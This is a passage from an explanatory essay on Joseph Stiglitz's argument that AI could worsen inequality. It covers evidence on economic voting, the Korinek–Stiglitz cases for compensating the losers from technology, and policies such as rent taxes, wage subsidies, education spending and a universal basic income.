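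Studies of individual voters are less favourable to Stiglitz. The political scientist Diana Mutz used surveys of the same people from 2012 and 2016. In *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote* (2018), she reported that changes in people's finances had little effect on whether they moved towards Trump. She put more weight on white Americans' fear of losing their dominant position and on worries about America's standing in the world. In *Identity Crisis* (2018), John Sides, Michael Tesler and Lynn Vavreck also emphasised attitudes to race and immigration. But the sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed Mutz's data that year and concluded that economic interests could have mattered at least as much as status.

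These findings conflict less than they seem to. When a factory closes, people in the town who still have jobs may change their votes too, and a worker who loses a respected trade loses status as well as income. Even so, "fairly unambiguous" was too strong, because Stiglitz was citing correlations between hard times and votes for Trump, which don't show that the hard times caused the votes.

The 1930s don't provide a simple precedent either. In *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (2008), Gary King and colleagues found that unemployed Germans tended to turn to the Communists. The Nazis gained more from people who were struggling but at less risk of unemployment, such as shopkeepers and small farmers. The Depression could therefore help destroy German democracy even though the unemployed were not the Nazis' main source of new votes.

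Stiglitz's warning also depends on the leaders whom angry voters elect going on to dismantle democracy, which the studies of the 2016 vote did not test. And AI may affect different voters than industrial robots did. Robots mostly replaced factory workers, while the clearest signs of harm from AI so far are among people in their early twenties, many of them in office jobs. They may well be angry if they can't find work, but the 2016 election is weak evidence about which politicians they would support.

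## Why Stiglitz says policy decides the outcome

Stiglitz doesn't think AI has to leave workers poorer. In their 2017 paper, Korinek and Stiglitz examine five cases to find out when a new technology can make everyone better off. In some, a government only has to move money from winners to losers. In others, it also has to deal with failing markets or influence what companies invent.

### When everyone can gain

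With perfect insurance against new inventions, everyone would gain. Since that insurance doesn't exist, the government has to compensate the losers itself.

Compensating workers is easiest if markets otherwise work well and redistributing money costs nothing. An invention that lets the economy produce more then leaves enough for the winners to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but somebody has to make them pay. Without compensation, Korinek and Stiglitz write, workers behave rationally when they resist new machines, as the Luddites did in English textile mills two centuries ago. Even restoring their old incomes may not win them over. In experiments where one person proposes how to split some money and another can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, people often turn down splits that seem unfair.

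In practice, the taxes that fund redistribution can discourage work and investment. If they do so too much, governments can't fully compensate workers without leaving the winners worse off than they were before the invention. The invention then helps some people at the expense of others, and whether it is worth having depends on how much more a dollar matters to a poor worker than to a rich innovator. Korinek and Stiglitz can't rule this out, but they think it is less likely if governments are willing to change patent, competition and labour law as well as taxes.

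Markets can also work so badly that an invention hurts everyone, even if redistribution is free. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of American farming before the Great Depression. Better methods lowered crop prices and farmers' incomes. Many farmers needed to leave for the cities, but their farms had lost value and they couldn't borrow the money to move. Farmers also stopped buying factory goods, so city workers suffered too. On this account, the problem lasted until the Second World War, when the government created factory jobs and trained people for them. Most economists put more weight on bank failures and monetary policy in explaining the Depression, but the example shows why workers may need both money and help moving.

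Finally, companies may choose the wrong inventions. In high-frequency trading, firms spend heavily to trade a fraction of a second before their rivals. Each firm gains by being faster, but if they all speed up equally, they have spent the money without getting ahead. A government could make all of them better off by discouraging the race. Korinek and Stiglitz say this probably doesn't describe most AI inventions.

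Observers usually see only that some people have gained and others have lost, so they can't easily tell which case a country is in. "Everyone" also has to mean broad groups such as workers and entrepreneurs, because almost any invention hurts somebody, even if only the owner of a rival company.

### Compensating workers for the machines

In the example of machines that do the same work as people, human workers' income fell from 50 to 41.7, while owners of ordinary capital gained 10. A government could tax 8.3 of that gain and give it to the workers, returning them to 50. Those owners would still have 51.7, more than they started with, and the owners of the machines would keep their 18.3.

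This leaves a little room for waste. If the government took the whole 10 and lost a sixth of it in costs, workers would still get their 8.3. If it lost more, the owners of the machines would have to pay some of the tax. They would also have to pay if workers were to get any share of the growth, because the 8.3 only returns workers to where they began.

Korinek and Stiglitz add the caveat that the government has to be able to tell old capital from new. A tax on buildings that already stand doesn't discourage anyone from building them. But in the example, wages recovered because capital grew from 100 to 144, and a tax on the additional 44 would discourage the investment that workers need. Investors may also suspect that today's new capital will be taxed as old capital next time.

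Land is easier to tax because its owners can't respond by making less of it. In the example with scarce land, landowners gained 50 and workers lost 25, so taxing the landowners 25 and giving it to the workers would restore the workers' income and leave the landowners with a gain of 25.

### The same technology in different countries

The calculations show that compensation is possible, but not that policy greatly affects inequality in real economies. Stiglitz supports that claim by comparing countries, as he did in London. In the 2021 conversation with Korinek that GovAI published, he added that similar countries differ markedly in inequality even before taxes and transfers, and concluded that most inequality comes from laws and institutions. His American examples included labour laws that weaken unions, bankruptcy rules that favour banks over students, and company law that lets chief executives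 largely set their own pay.

Germany has long had more industrial robots per factory worker than the United States, and it has less income inequality. This is a rough test, but it gives Stiglitz some support against the objection that some countries may be more equal because their firms automate less, even with access to the same technology.

Daron Acemoglu gave technology a larger role at a 2020 event with Stiglitz and Diane Coyle. He said labour's share of American income had fallen by almost ten percentage points in about 15 years from around 2000 (GovAI, *Daron Acemoğlu, Diane Coyle, and Joseph Stiglitz on COVID-19*). He thought automation was the main reason, though mostly through older machines and software rather than AI. For four decades after the Second World War, new kinds of work for people had roughly balanced the work machines took over. In the three decades before he spoke,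 automation had been 30 to 40 per cent faster and the creation of new work 30 to 40 per cent slower.

But Acemoglu also thought that policy had encouraged the automation. American taxes on labour had stayed roughly constant, while taxes on software and equipment had fallen almost to zero. Suppose a person can do a job for $100 and a machine can do it for $105. Using the machine is wasteful, but a $10 tax break makes it cheaper. He called this one of the three main causes, though not the biggest.

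So both men believe governments can steer technology, and they differ more about what has gone wrong so far. The difference matters for unions, which Stiglitz wants to strengthen. Acemoglu warned that if machines keep improving and people don't, employers will respond to demands for higher pay by automating.

### Changing what companies invent

Governments can steer technology by changing what it costs to use. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest taxing capital and ending companies' tax deduction for interest payments, to reduce machines' advantage over workers. A carbon tax would encourage inventors to save energy instead of labour. Stiglitz also wants public research money to go to technologies that assist workers. He blames low interest rates for making machines cheap, but central banks face a dilemma because they usually cut rates to create jobs.

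Bill Gates has proposed a tax on robots. Stiglitz compared the idea to a tax on pollution, because the public bears some of the cost when a company replaces workers who then can't find jobs. Korinek and colleagues point out that robots are hard to distinguish from other machines. Software would be even harder to classify, since the same scan-reading program might replace a radiologist in one hospital and assist one in another.

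Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find in *Steering Technological Progress* that steering does the most good where the safety net is weak. As machines make labour less valuable, steering becomes more useful up to a point, then less useful. Beyond that point, governments do better to rely more on redistribution, because there is little sense in protecting demand for work that is worth almost nothing.

The United States has recently done the opposite. A 2025 tax law permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment immediately, which makes machines cheaper relative to workers.

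### Taxing winners and weakening monopolies

Stiglitz prefers to raise money by taxing rents. He said in 2021 that billionaires would probably work just as hard for $16 billion as for $160 billion. He may be right about the billionaires, but their investors also have to be willing to take risks. If an investor puts $1 million into each of ten companies, nine fail and the tenth returns $12 million, the investor makes $2 million overall. A 50 per cent tax on the successful company's $11 million gain would turn that profit into a loss of $3.5 million. If the investor could deduct the nine failures, the tax would be only $1 million, leaving a $1 million profit. A tax on rents therefore has to take account of failed investments as well as successful ones.

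Competition law reduces rents before governments have to tax them. But when rivals force a company to cut its prices, its biggest customers benefit most. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore think low-skilled workers might benefit more from programmes aimed at them and funded by high taxes on rents. Governments have made some use of competition law. In 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search. In 2025 the court ordered Google to share some of its data with rivals, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

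Shorter patents would work in a similar way. Once a patent ends, others can copy the invention and prices fall, but if patents are too short, people will invent less. Stiglitz has noted that AI companies can get around this by keeping their methods secret. In 2025 he also called for stronger protection of some intellectual property, telling Columbia Business School that AI companies should pay the news organisations and others whose work they use. That would spread the gains more widely, but a rich AI company could afford the payments more easily than a new competitor.

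All these policies might slow innovation. Stiglitz accepted this in his April 2018 slides, writing that the best pace for workers is probably well below the fastest possible. One can test this with the figures from his lecture, in which labour's share falls from 62 to 50 per cent. If a policy kept the share at 62 per cent but reduced growth from 2 per cent a year to 1.5 per cent, workers would be better off for about 44 years, assuming the share would otherwise have fallen at once. If the policy reduced growth to 1 per cent, they would be better off for only about 22 years. The calculation leaves out benefits that don't appear in income, such as a cure that arrives sooner.

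### Wages, care work and education

Stiglitz would spend much of the money on jobs. One method is a wage subsidy. If a café must pay at least $15 an hour and a dishwasher's work is worth only $12 to it, the café won't hire one. If the government pays $3 of the wage, the café might. The drawback is that the government may also subsidize jobs that would have existed anyway. The United States has had a similar policy since 1975, the earned income tax credit, which tops up the incomes of low-paid workers.

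He would also pay people more to teach and to care for the sick and the old. He said in 2021 that wages for this work were low because of a history of discrimination against the women and people of colour who did it. Governments employ or fund many of these workers, so they can raise pay directly, and private employers then have to compete. But if the budget is fixed, higher pay means fewer jobs, so this remedy depends heavily on the taxes.

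Workers can also bargain for more when unemployment is low, because employers can't easily replace them and they can find other jobs if they quit. This is why Stiglitz counts full employment as a policy against inequality. Scientific American's *Unregulated AI Will Worsen Inequality, Warns Nobel-Winning Economist Joseph Stiglitz* mentions strikes as another check on automation. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI by striking in 2023.

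His most ambitious proposal in London was for education. He compared it to the GI Bill, the 1944 law that paid for American veterans to study and sent about 2.2 million of them to college. Times Higher Education quotes him as saying, "If we could afford it then, we can afford it now." He said that American debt was about 137 per cent of national income at the end of the war. The usual figures are lower, between 106 and 119 per cent depending on the definition, and the debt has since climbed back towards that level. His argument is stronger on income, since Americans are several times richer than in 1945.

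It is less clear what people should study. The veterans were preparing for an economy that needed more skilled workers, whereas AI seems to be hurting young people's chances in some jobs that require a degree. Stiglitz called education only "part of the answer", along with measures such as antitrust law. England's maximum tuition fee, which he showed on a slide when it was £9,250, rose to £9,535 in 2025.

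### Why not a basic income?

Stiglitz rejected universal basic income in April 2018 because it would replace a worker's wage without replacing the meaning and status that come with a job. If work has this value, a government does more good by subsidising jobs than by giving people the same money directly. But he and Korinek had also noted that most people find meaning in retirement.

By 2021 he had a more practical reason to oppose UBI for the next 30 or 40 years. He thought the world would need many workers in that time to replace fossil fuels, repair infrastructure and improve education. Korinek asked whether he would change his mind if AI moved faster than expected. Stiglitz said he couldn't see a surplus of labour in that period even if progress was very rapid, and that if one did come, society would "step up to that emergency".

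This answer is too confident. Plenty of useful work helps workers only if they can do it and machines can't do it more cheaply. An unemployed young programmer can't wire a solar farm without training, and the faster AI improves, the less time there is to retrain. A government that waits for the emergency may also have no system for paying people.

Korinek and colleagues were more cautious in 2022. They still put jobs first but saw a case for UBI experiments, because switching to UBI would be complicated. They reported that small trials had generally had little effect on how much people worked. In a larger American trial, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that people who received $1,000 a month for three years worked just over an hour less a week. Such trials can't show what would happen if everyone got the money and had to pay for it.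 Giving $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost roughly a tenth of the country's national income, before any savings on other benefits.

Korinek and colleagues also suggest that companies receiving government help or building on publicly funded research should give shares to a fund that all citizens own. Everyone would then have some income from capital if income from work declined.

### Winners in another country

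A government can tax only the winners within its jurisdiction. Suppose an American bank replaces a call centre in the Philippines with software from California. The Philippines loses wages and tax revenue, while the gains go to companies in the United States. Even if the gains are far larger than the losses, the Philippine government can't tax those gains to compensate its workers, and the American government has little reason to.

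Stiglitz worries that AI could also stop poorer countries from growing richer the way much of East Asia did, by exporting goods made with cheap labour. Korinek and colleagues want international rules that let countries tax digital business within their borders. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent for multinationals, but in January 2026 they exempted American companies from its main provisions. A minimum tax also does little for a country where a company books no profits.

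### Will governments do it?

Innovators as a group might be wise to share their gains and avoid a revolt. But Korinek and Stiglitz point out that a single company has little effect on inequality across the economy, so it has more to gain by lobbying for its own tax exemptions. They didn't try to solve this problem in 2017.

Stiglitz saw reasons for both hope and doubt in the government's response to the pandemic. Congress approved almost $3 trillion of support within months. It also required employers to provide paid sick leave for COVID-19. After lobbying, however, it exempted companies with more than 500 workers, which employed almost half of the private workforce.

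By 2026 Stiglitz was gloomier. Gioino (2026), in *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job*, quotes his complaint that the "tech bros" promoting AI are also pushing for smaller government. He said this would weaken the institutions that have to help people move to new work. Not all technology leaders fit his description. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped fund the trial that Vivalt and colleagues studied, although a donation to research costs much less than the taxes Stiglitz has in mind.

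He also told Fortune (2026) that investment in AI was a bubble propping up the American economy. He expects it to burst, which could leave workers looking for new jobs in a recession. He thinks those who get through the transition may find AI a useful assistant.

Stiglitz has taken his case to governments and voters. South Africa's president chose him to lead an expert panel on inequality for the 2025 summit of the G20, a group of large economies. In Columbia University's *Nobel Laureate economist Joseph Stiglitz warns of 'inequality emergency' (ABC Radio)* (2025), he says the emergency is worldwide. His website lists a September 2026 letter from Nobel Prize winners supporting Proposition 40, a proposed tax on California's billionaires. According to Hindustan Times' *Progressive AI agenda required for a balance between winners, losers* (2026), he called in November for a "progressive AI agenda"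 to balance the interests of winners and losers.
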